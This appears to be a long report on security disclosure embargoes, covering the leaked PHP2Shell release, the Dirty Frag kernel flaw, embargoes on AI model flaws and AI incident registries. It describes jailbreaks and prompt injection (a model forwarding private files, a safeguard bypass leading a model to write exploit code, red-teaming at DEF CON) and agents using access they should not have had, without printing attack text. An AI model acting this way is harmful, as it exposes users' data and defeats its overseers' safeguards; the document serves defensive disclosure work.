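| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report that an attacker could use the weakness to run code on a server |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 17 October | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE IDs start to spread online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces a release for 14:00 the next day, a day earlier than planned |
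| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after it deletes the original |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the earliest of several exploits |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software security company, publishes packages that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

One early leak came from a self-employed consultant who did not know about the embargo. Using the name petecooper, the consultant posted the two IDs on the forum Hacker News, hoping to warn people who follow PHP's four-week release cycle. In an apology quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant said that a contact had said there was no embargo, and that the contact's own source had told her the same. Other leaks were circulating, so this post may not have been decisive.

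A CVE ID contains no technical information, but the post also said that the vulnerabilities allowed server takeover and affected versions back to PHP 5. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports that the security company watchTowr then confirmed that the IDs were due for disclosure. Within hours, a researcher had posted what were supposedly the full details, with two exploits, according to iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026).

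Akamai, a company that protects websites, later defended a vendor that had confirmed the leak without giving details. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* criticised the researcher who published exploit code before the fix. That distinction is sensible, although attackers learn from even a bare confirmation that the search is worth their time.

Accounts of the case disagree about the order of events. The Hindustan Times says that PHP gave 18 hours' notice so that defenders could prepare, and that the video leaked afterwards. The video did leak after the notice, but the IDs had leaked four and a half hours before it, and that leak prompted the notice. Infosecurity Magazine treats 21 October as the original release date and the forum post's date of 22 October as an error. According to the foundation, the release was planned for 22 October until the leak.

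PHP could have released the fix as soon as the IDs leaked. It waited because distributors were still packaging the fix, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Waiting overnight was reasonable because many people get PHP from a distributor, and an immediate release would have shown attackers the fix before those people could install it. The foundation also watched the exploits that circulated that evening and found none that worked.

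Keeping to 14:00 the next day is harder to defend. In its notice, PHP had reserved the right to release earlier if details became public or attacks began. By 07:41, copies of the video were spreading and anyone could take apart Chainguard's packages to study the fix. Amazon had also seen exploits, though PHP may not have known that. Some distributors may still have needed the remaining six hours, but everyone else who ran PHP was also waiting for the release.

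Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had consulted several other researchers, released the fix to everyone, not only customers, and told the group at once. His defence is partly persuasive if exploits were already circulating. But the early packages helped only people who could use them, and gave attackers a fixed version to compare with the old one.

Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October, after government agencies advised organisations to consider disconnecting systems they could not patch. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia among them. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the site carrying its own guidance on the problem. The owners of these sites had no fix to install that morning, though some of the sites would probably have closed briefly even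 after an orderly release.

### What attackers achieved

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement. The count rose to tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by that night. Few attempts seem to have succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attack by 22 October.

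Four days later there was still no known break-in at a real organisation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoy servers that he had set up to be easier to break into. The security group Unit 42 had withdrawn a statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the PHP vulnerabilities.

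On 28 October Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run on PHP. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, the intruder in the US network used a firewall to reach a stored password and then tried to get into every user's account. ITPro reported that only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed by mid-November, mainly through firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet.

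The true number may be higher, because one form of the attack can read passwords from a server without leaving a program behind. How much the leak contributed is also unclear, since attackers could study the official fix from 14:00 on 21 October anyway.

The attempt on 17 October is more worrying for anyone planning an embargo. It was a single attempt on a decoy, although TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* treats it as the start of the attacks. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the weakness. Either someone had leaked it or someone else had found it, so the embargo may have failed three days before the forum post. Amazon announced the attempt only after the release, perhaps because it had to search older records to find evidence of it.

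### Dirty Frag, May 2026

The Dirty Frag embargo covered a vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It was meant to last five days. The Decoder gives this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late April | The team Xint Code publishes Copy Fail, another kernel vulnerability, which it found with a one-hour AI scan |
| Within days | Iranian attackers use Copy Fail to take over servers |
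| Early May, about a week after Copy Fail | The researcher Hyunwoo Kim has a five-day embargo with Linux distributors on Dirty Frag, so that they can prepare patches together |
| Within hours | Other people, who had independently found the same class of vulnerability, publish it |
| As the details spread | No distributor has a patch ready |
| Within 24 hours | Microsoft confirms that attackers are using the vulnerability |

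On this account, nobody who had agreed to the embargo broke it, so stricter terms or fewer recipients would not have helped. Even a one-day embargo would have been too long. Copy Fail may have been the warning sign, because publishing a kernel vulnerability gives other researchers a reason to look for similar ones. Kim and the distributors needed a workaround they could publish on the first day.

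PHP's embargo lasted much longer after rediscovery. Calif and OpenAI privately reported the same underlying cause on the same day, and Wiz privately reported further attacks 13 days later. As far as anyone knew, the weakness still stayed secret until October. Calif was working within OpenAI's programme for open-source projects, so the matching dates are weaker evidence of how easily a stranger would have found the weakness.

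### Should AI-found bugs stay private?

A week before Dirty Frag, open-source maintainers were arguing about whether such embargoes were worth the trouble. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large projects, started the discussion on 28 April on oss-security, a public mailing list. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was "sorely tempted" to assume that other people could easily find any vulnerability a researcher had found with AI, and to stop handling such reports under embargo.

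Stanley gave more practical reasons the next day. His projects had so many reports that handling them all in private was causing accidents that broke embargoes before fixes were ready or distributors had enough notice. Developers were also coping with the load by putting embargoed reports into public AI services. If the reports were public from the start, many more people could help with the fixes.

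Tarreau (2026), who develops the web traffic program HAProxy, went further in the same discussion, writing that embargoes "now play against security". He argued that while maintainers wait, users remain exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He had begun merging and releasing fixes promptly, leaving unnecessary details out of each change's public description.

This approach still relies on some secrecy, which offers weak protection now that attackers can use AI to study code changes. A vague description also gives users less reason to update quickly.

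Stanley passed on several arguments from colleagues who wanted to keep embargoes. They pointed to contracts that rule out training on customers' data, and said that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the 90-day maximum embargo in Stanley's projects. They also argued that AI searches are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could repeat one amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any bug.

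The points about contracts and training concern leaks through AI services. An outsider can still search the code independently, and cost will not stop many people, as the cheap searches by Chin and colleagues showed.

A better argument for secrecy is that repairs can take a long time. If Calif and OpenAI had published their reports on 11 August, attackers would have had ten weeks to target servers that nobody could patch. Secrecy achieves very little when a maintainer can repair a bug in an afternoon, and Tarreau's practice makes sense in such cases.

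A workaround can also make secrecy unnecessary. After the October release, PHP's developers faced a related weakness that affects only an unusual setup. They publicly advised users to switch off one feature and left the fix for the next regular release (PHP *News Archive*, 2026).

Stanley did not abandon embargoes in the end, but said he would keep reminding colleagues to avoid them unless necessary. On 20 May Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, listed several other projects whose maintainers seemed to agree with Stanley's original suggestion. They included the Linux kernel, whose instructions for reporting security bugs he linked to, and BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, which help computers find websites by name. GNOME's later 30-day rule is a compromise that keeps a private period but shortens it.

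### Warning signs and prepared responses

| Cause of failure | Warning sign | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone told early leaks it | A CVE ID or release date appears online, or a stranger asks about it | Confirm the product, severity and release time only, and ask distributors how soon they can be ready |
| Someone else finds it | A second report arrives, a similar bug becomes public, or a decoy server records an attack | Shorten the embargo and prepare a workaround for immediate publication |
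| A public fix reveals it | A code change, test version or new traffic filter appears in public | Assume that attackers have noticed, and release the fix as soon as most users could install it |
| One party publishes first | A recipient asks to go early, plans publicity or disputes the credit | Ask the others to release at once if they are ready, and publish the workaround if they are not |
| There are too many reports | Replies slow down, or someone sends private details to a public list | Handle minor bugs in public and keep secrecy for serious ones that need a long repair |

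The easiest precaution against a leak is to put the embargo terms at the top of every message, because recipients will forward it. The PHP Foundation warns maintainers that GitHub's private advisories have no field for an embargo or a disclosure date. Someone who sees only the advisory could easily conclude that there is no embargo.

Preparing a fix can also reveal information before release day. On the morning of 21 October, the researcher Kevin Beaumont used public test versions of PHP to work out the likely version numbers of the fixed releases. This revealed nothing about the weakness, but a careless code change could have.

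Traffic filters can also reveal a vulnerability, because attackers can send test requests, see which ones are blocked and infer what the filter is looking for. In *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship*, Fastly complains that another vendor imposed a filter across its network before the official disclosure. Fastly does not name the vendor, but it competes with Cloudflare and has a commercial reason to criticise a faster rival. Cloudflare had filters running by the time PHP released its fix and included its free customers, many of whom would have been slow to update. Filters therefore seem worth deploying early once details have leaked, but not while the vulnerability is still secret.

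A dispute between a company and the finder is another sign that an embargo may break down. In May 2026 Microsoft condemned the publication of six vulnerabilities in its products without prior notice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures* reports that someone claiming to be the finder accused Microsoft of deleting their reporting account, refusing to pay and making threats. Nobody had verified those claims. A company that sees such a dispute developing could bring in a neutral coordinator before the finder gives up on private reporting.

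Overload is easier to measure. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time. A project in that position should decide which reports need secrecy before it accepts another embargo.

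### What a fallback plan should contain

The parties should write the fallback plan when the embargo starts, because there will be little time later. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP in *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that exploit code used to appear a month or two after disclosure and now takes hours or days. PHP needed four and a half hours after the leak to publish its notice. A plan should contain:

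- A finished notice with the product, severity and release time, but no technical details. PHP's notice, which Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) describes, did not say which versions were affected, so administrators had to assume that all of them were.
- A tested workaround, or advice on what to switch off if there isn't one.
- The name of one person who can change the release time at any hour, with a deputy and up-to-date contact details for every recipient.
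- A separate response to a rumour, to leaked technical details and to an actual attack.
- A rule for how many distributors must be ready before an early release, such as those that supply 80% of users.
- Help for users whom the main fix will miss. PHP also released source fixes for three unsupported versions, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), but a popular volunteer-run package site had no update that day.
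- An arrangement with a company that runs decoy servers, so that someone is looking for attacks while the embargo is still in force.

In the earlier example of the compression library, two distributors receive the patch on 7 April 2027 and the release is due on 12 April. Suppose the CVE ID appears on a forum on 9 April, with no details. The organiser publishes the notice that day and asks the distributors how long they need. If both can be ready by the next afternoon, the release moves to 10 April. If a working exploit appears overnight, the maintainer releases the source fix immediately, and the organiser publishes the workaround for people still waiting for their distributor's update.

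### How many people to tell

News of an embargo spreads beyond the people on the list, and some retellings may leave out the terms. Suppose 30 people each hear about a release through two retellings, as the PHP consultant did, and each retelling independently has a 95% chance of including the embargo terms. The chance that all 60 retellings include them is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one leaves them out.

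A shorter list would have prevented only some of PHP's trouble, though. The video came from Calif, which PHP could hardly have excluded because Calif had found the weakness. The early fix came from a company that supplied PHP to its own users, so PHP had a good reason to include it. With Dirty Frag, the length of the list made no difference because outsiders published first.

Limiting what each recipient gets and how long they hold it is more useful, as OpenAI's five-stage plan does. A distributor may need the patch only for the two or three days that packaging takes, and a hosting company can schedule staff knowing only the day and hour of the release. For a contest organiser, that usually means telling the maintainer first and adding distributors only when a tested patch exists.

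## Embargoes on flaws in AI models

The PHP and Dirty Frag embargoes failed, but the people running them at least knew to wait for a patch that would remove the weakness. A developer who receives a report about an AI model may be unable to make such a patch, so it is much less clear when the embargo should end.

### Why model flaws resist patching

A software bug usually sits in particular lines of code, and correcting those lines stops the attack every time. When a language model follows instructions in a malicious email, the behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training rather than any single line of code, and the same attack can work on one attempt and fail on the next. Cattell and colleagues point out that a model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states. Its developer can retrain it, change its design or add a filter, but these steps usually make the bad behaviour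 rarer without ruling it out.

Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* describes an early case in which the company privately reported a prompt injection weakness in GPT-3 to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Preamble says there was no quick fix and that the weakness remained months later. Gray Swan's competition entrants were still exploiting the same kind of weakness in 2026.

When one developer fixes a flaw, other developers' models may remain exposed, because the same attack often works on several models. The flaw can also return when the developer retrains the model. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot change copies that people have downloaded.

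### When 2 successes in 100 count as a fix

Suppose an attack makes an AI assistant forward private files in 40 of 100 trials. The developer changes the model, and the attack then works in 2 of 100. The improvement is real, since the 95% confidence intervals, a standard measure of uncertainty, don't overlap. They run from about 30% to 50% for the old success rate and from about 0.2% to 7% for the new one.

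That second range is wide when an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50). The chance is about 11% at the bottom of the range and about 97% at the top.

More trials would narrow the interval. If the attack worked in 20 of 1,000, the interval would be roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. To be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 trials without a single success, because an attack with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. Even if the developer has cut the true rate to 0.2%, the model will fail this test about 45% of the time.

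The figure of 2 in 100 can also understate the true success rate. Suppose the developer tried ten different changes, each of which leaves a true success rate of 5%, and reported the best result. There is a 72% chance that at least one of the ten would show two or fewer successes in 100 trials. The developer should therefore choose a change and then run fresh trials on it.

A model trained on a reported attack may learn to recognise that attack's wording but remain vulnerable to reworded versions. Someone outside the company should write new versions that the developer has not seen and report their success rate separately.

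Whether to end the embargo at 2% depends on how many attempts publication would bring and how much harm one success could do. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, they steal files 400 times at the 40% success rate before the repair and 20 times at the 2% rate after it. If publishing the attack text brought more than 20,000 attempts a month, there would be more thefts than before the repair. Where a single success could do great harm, as with a jailbreak that gives instructions for a weapon, 2% is too high at any number of attempts. In either case, the organiser can publish the existence of the flaw, the products affected and both success rates while withholding the attack text.

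### A measured fix in practice: Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but does not give the number of trials.

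The filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, and Anthropic does not say how many. That figure matters because a developer could stop every attack by making the model refuse everything. A developer who claims to have fixed a model should report the attack's success rate and the share of ordinary requests refused, both before and after the change.

How much there was to fix is also disputed. Anthropic found that at least eight other models, some much less capable, could produce the same exploit code. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work.

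Anthropic's draft severity scale measures a jailbreak against what other available tools can do. Its example is a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A finding can therefore stop needing secrecy even if nobody fixes the model.

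### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Software vulnerabilities have a general definition, but the same model behaviour may be a flaw in one product and intended in another. Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed judging each model against its own documentation, in a process they call coordinated flaw disclosure.

The vendor first extends the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. The extended card states the system's purpose, with measurable claims where possible, and lists known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within a year. For example, the vendor of a malware detector might promise each large customer that the detector will miss no more than 10% of malicious files. A single missed file would not count as a flaw, but a customer who finds that the detector misses 30% would have one to report.

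The finder submits sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have given. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim and whether the behaviour contradicts the model's card. It may reject a report because the finder picked unrepresentative samples. The finder can then appeal to an independent panel, which may ask to see the vendor's confidential data.

Software would automatically rerun the samples to verify the report, then save them to check whether the flaw returns in later versions. Cattell and colleagues also want vendors to be able to train on reported samples. Samples used in training would be a poor test of whether the underlying tendency had gone, so the vendor should hold some back.

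The main weakness is that the vendor writes the card, so a vendor that promises little has few reportable flaws. Cattell and colleagues call the card for one Mistral model sparse and incomplete. They propose a "common use" clause to limit this weakness. If enough people use a general-purpose model for something its card does not mention, that use comes into scope.

The proposal gives less guidance on timing. It cites researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. That is a common deadline for disclosing software flaws, but the example does not show what to do if an attack still works occasionally on day 90.

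### The DEF CON trial in 2024

AI Village tested the idea at DEF CON in August 2024. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful requests and replies. The organisers deliberately included claims in the model card that the system could not meet. According to a participant's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one claim was that the system would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

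*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day competition in which 495 participants submitted 200 reports and the judges paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The judges asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. The software logged every prompt and reply, so participants could not hide the attempts in which the model had behaved well.

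The judges sent most reports back after a first check, usually because the participant had shown only one example of a known kind of failure, though one working exploit is often enough in a security bounty. During the first day, the judges added a $50 reward for interesting single examples and kept the $500 reward for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce single jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying for them by the end of the day. One security engineer was frustrated by the stricter rule but then demonstrated broader failures and earned $2,350 in all.

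The demand for more evidence was sound. A model that refuses 95% of toxic questions will still answer at least two out of 20 about 26% of the time, but it will answer at least ten out of 100 only about 3% of the time. Even 100 questions are weak evidence if the participant chose them because the model answered them.

The participant whose account CSET published won the prize for the best single report. The report showed that OLMo would give legal advice and invent the contents of laws that do not exist. The judges asked for 20 different prompts, up from eight, before they would pay the higher reward. They then changed the model card to warn against using the model for legal advice, which did not change the model's behaviour. Other OLMo documents, which participants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice.

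McGregor and colleagues argue that the card's warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two known cases in which lawyers filed court papers citing invented rulings. That depends on users reading the card, and the trial did not measure whether they do.

The reports also exposed a mistake in how the organisers had joined the two models. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the reply. This made jailbreaks easier and caused some of the reported failures. A finder who reports only the model's name may send the report to a company that cannot fix the problem.

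The judges seem to have been less independent than Cattell and colleagues had planned. They came mainly from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, while volunteers helped participants argue their case. Several judges also wrote the published account. The trial did not test an embargo, because the organisers had promised to publish all the data. McGregor and colleagues say it is still an open question what to disclose and when.

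### "Mind the Gap" and the objections to it

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mind the Gap*, argue that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". They give seven differences between AI and ordinary software:

- Companies often keep models and training data secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce a flaw.
- Most kinds of attack are already known to work on many models, so the useful news is which ones people are using.
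- One kind of attack has countless variations, too many for a company to handle each as a separate event.
- Defences for large models are immature, so there may be no fix to wait for.
- The cause may lie in the training data, a reused model or the code, and it may be impossible to prove which.
- The same error matters more in some products. Confusing red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but hardly matters at a supermarket checkout.
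- Attackers can sometimes reach the same goal with or without attacking the AI itself. They can copy a model by sending it many queries or by stealing the file.

To address the lack of a fix, they propose a "disclosure dataset". Organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, giving developers time to restrict access and material for strengthening the next version. They also want an independent body to check reports, if necessary by reproducing the flaw on a different model so that the original stays secret.

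Others think the software approach can be made to work. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They call for a time-limited embargo, after which finders could describe their work in general terms. Google has said that such repairs need long-term effort, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

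Their own evidence supports both sides. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, made by combining simple public techniques. Blocking one of these would leave an attacker many others. Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "fix". Barton-Cooper and Gleave use it to mean stopping a reported jailbreak, while Bieringer and colleagues use it to mean removing the weakness behind it. An embargo on the text of one attack needs only the first kind of fix.

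Software embargoes do not depend on a fix either, because deadlines like Project Zero's exist for cases where none arrives. The lack of a reliable repair for flaws in AI models is therefore a reason to set a firm publication date, and only weakly supports abandoning software practice altogether. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, by an organiser of the DEF CON trials, similarly argues for bringing AI into the existing disclosure system.

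Reporting flaws in batches delays urgent warnings, and a leaked batch would give attackers many working attack texts at once. Batches work better for the thousands of routine attacks that a contest produces than for a single dangerous jailbreak, which needs its own report and publication date.

### Choosing an end condition

Suppose an attack works on models from four developers. The finder reports it to all of them on 1 March 2027 and sets a 90-day limit. Developer A changes its hosted model and passes an agreed test on 20 March. Developer B passes on 10 May. Developer C never replies. Developer D releases an improved open-weight model on 15 April, but many people keep running the old one.

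| The embargo ends when | Date in this example | Effect for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | 30 May | Users have time to add filters or switch models, but old copies stay vulnerable |
| The attack's success rate has fallen to an agreed level | 20 March if only A must pass, never if all four must | A new release can pass the test, but old copies cannot improve |
| Developers have replaced the vulnerable models | Never | Nobody can withdraw the copies that people have downloaded |
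| All affected developers have received notice | 1 March | The original developer knows, but most people running or adapting copies do not |

Of these conditions for ending an embargo, only a fixed date both gives developers time to fix the flaw and is certain to arrive. The attack may still work well on that date, so the terms should specify whether the text of the attack will be published then or only a description.

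A measured drop in the attack's success rate works better as a reason to publish early. It rewards a quick repair, provided that an outsider runs the test and the parties agree beforehand on the number of trials, the acceptable success rate and which models must pass. If A's result alone ended the embargo, the attack would be published while customers of the other three still had no repair.

Old attacks can work on newer models, as some did on Gemini 3 Pro in Gray Swan's reruns, so withholding results until a model is replaced doesn't ensure that they are safe to publish. A developer that keeps an old version on sale could also postpone publication for years.

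Notifying every developer makes sense as the first step of an embargo, but notice alone gives nobody time to act. It can also be hard to deliver. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Piao and colleagues found that many other AI vendors have no reporting channel. Confidentiality terms can also stop finders from notifying other affected vendors, though Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks requires no non-disclosure agreement and allows such notice. The FLARE-AI tool, built by Longpre and colleagues, can send one report to several recipients.

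Notifying users is even harder with open-weight models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, points out that disclosure must now account for modified copies that the original developer does not control. Nobody has a list of the people running these copies, so reaching them all requires a public warning. An early warning can identify the affected model and the access to remove from it without including the attack text.

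Keeping the text of an attack secret for a long time protects open-weight users less than customers of a hosted model, because an attacker can download an open-weight model and try variations without limit, unmonitored and with no account to lose. Once users have had time to add a filter or move to a newer release, further delay protects only those who were never going to do either, unless the same text also works on hosted models.

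In the example, the finder could publish a description and the measured success rates on 30 May, whatever C has done. The finder could also publish the attack text that day if it no longer works on the hosted models, or after one extension of a stated length if it still works. For a jailbreak that could help someone build a weapon, the finder might withhold the text indefinitely and have an independent panel review that decision every six months.

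Developers need to keep testing for a flaw after publication. If A retrains its model in the autumn and the flaw returns, attackers can immediately use the published attack text. A should therefore rerun the saved attack, and the reworded versions it has kept out of training, before it releases each new version of the model.

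## Filing flaws and incidents with registries

The finder in the last example reported an attack to four AI developers. One never replied, and nobody could name the people running the open-weight model. A private report reaches only the parties the finder knows about. A published paper reaches more people, but if someone encounters the same attack a year later, there is no agreed name for it, and the contest's website may no longer be online.

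An incident registry is a maintained collection of incident or flaw records with identifiers and a common format. The people who run it can group several accounts of one event, link similar cases and sometimes warn companies the finder has never heard of. The AI Incident Database, for example, gives each event an incident number and each document about it a report number. In September 2026 the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page listed incident 1691, a knife attack on three children in Zurich that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. A Swiss news report on the trial appeared under that number as report 7962. If the editors put later documents under the same number, a reader who finds one will find the rest.

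### The main registries

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, says its monitor gives policymakers a record of AI's negative outcomes. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, collects AI incidents alongside ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) sorts its cases into security, ethics and performance.

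The table compares these four with the CVE system and CERT/CC's VINCE. Many of the details come from Longpre and colleagues, who examined most of the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so a filer should check the current terms.

| Registry | What it accepts | Who may file | Who checks | What becomes public, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mainly harms and near-harms; the form also takes hazards and vulnerabilities | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Its editors | The entry, once editors accept it; most sources are already public |
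| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards, mainly from the press | Nobody, as there was no public form in 2025 | The OECD | Entries, after press coverage |
| MITRE's AI incident sharing | AI incidents, mainly attacks | Anyone | Unclear to filers | No set route to publication; MITRE shares reports with other organisations |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Anyone | Unclear to filers | The entry; timing unclear |
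| CVE | Security vulnerabilities in any technology | Anyone may request an ID | The numbering authority that assigns it | The record, on disclosure; the ID can exist privately before that |
| VINCE | Vulnerabilities, including those that affect several vendors | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | CERT/CC staff | A vulnerability note, if CERT/CC publishes one after coordination |

For a finding still under embargo, the CVE system and VINCE are safest because both have an established private stage. MITRE's scheme may also suit a victim who wants to warn others without going public, while the other three are mainly for publishing.

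The registries differ greatly in size. By 21 September 2026 the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1697, while the CVE programme had issued about 40 times as many IDs in 2026 alone. The OECD's count rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). AVID, VINCE and MITRE's scheme seem to have no current public totals.

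New collections keep appearing. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports that the Orca AI Incident Archive opened in September 2026 with 354 records about AI agents. A month later a German company launched ai-incidents.eu, which pools 25,824 records from seven existing collections. The companies that run them sell AI products or services, which may affect what they choose to include.

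On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft for a more private arrangement, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), companies would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, tell any affected organisation promptly and analyse the failures together. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participants would also have to disclose certain mishaps and preserve detailed records.

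SAFE could cover events that the CVE system misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, security specialist Jacob Krell points out that when an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue or identifier to publish. Krell expects near misses to be the most useful reports, because an agent's failed attempts to cross a boundary never make the news. The SAFE draft was only a request for comments, so nobody could plan a 2026 release around it.

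### What the survey of 12 reporting systems found

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to replace all these forms with a single one. Longpre and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

They first compared 12 reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). CERT/CC, MITRE and the US cyber agency CISA run three more. The other five are the AI Incident Database, AVID, AIAAIC (an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies), the OECD's proposed reporting format and Mozilla's bounty platform 0DIN.

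Many AI researchers did not know that these channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, existed. Those who did were unsure whether they could report anonymously or what would happen to their reports. Of the 12 systems, three allow anonymous reports, nine have a way to publish reports and eight have a process for sharing them with other organisations.

The systems also accept different kinds of reports. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its bounty covers only three. The forms classify harms in incompatible ways and range from seven fields on OpenAI's bounty form to 53 on MITRE's. Longer forms are not necessarily more useful. Developers said they need to know the model, its exact version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location. Of these details, most forms have a field only for the model's name.

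Three of the four developer forms have a process for sharing reports and a route to publication, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish reports or pass them to competitors. The survey did not record how often anyone uses these processes.

For someone running an embargo, the most serious gap is that only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about whether the finder has already gone public or soon will. People who receive reports said they need to know this because it affects which reports they handle first.

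If a flaw involves sexual images of children, even possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime, and few of the systems warn reporters about this.

### How FLARE-AI works

Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The largest groups were 14 academic researchers and nine staff of AI developers, and the rest included people from incident databases, coordination centres and bounty platforms. Some security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found.

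People who file reports wanted a short form, and people who receive them wanted detail. The team's compromise has six required fields and up to 30 in all, with later questions depending on earlier answers. The form begins with three questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

Anyone who answers "yes" to the third question stops the ordinary report and is directed to the proper authorities. The first two answers sort all other reports into four types: vulnerabilities, hazards, security incidents and other real-world incidents.

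Reports can be hard to classify. The worked example in the FLARE-AI paper describes researchers who extracted part of a commercial model's parameters through its public interface. It lists "testing" as the method of discovery but also marks the case as real-world harm. That is defensible, because the researchers did obtain confidential information from a live product. Another filer could just as reasonably have called it a vulnerability, and the two reports would then be counted in different totals.

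When the form is complete, the reporter can download a file that other organisations' software can read, and choose who should receive it. FLARE-AI suggests developers, coordinators and databases that match the report. It does not keep reports on a central server by default, so a recipient has to keep the lasting record. Without stored reports, FLARE-AI cannot do much tracking, although Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, describes it as a site for reporting and tracking harms.

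The paper describes sending a report automatically to recipients chosen from dozens of organisations. But on the day of release, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called the site a demo in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, and said it delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them. For the other organisations, it produced a file and a list of addresses.

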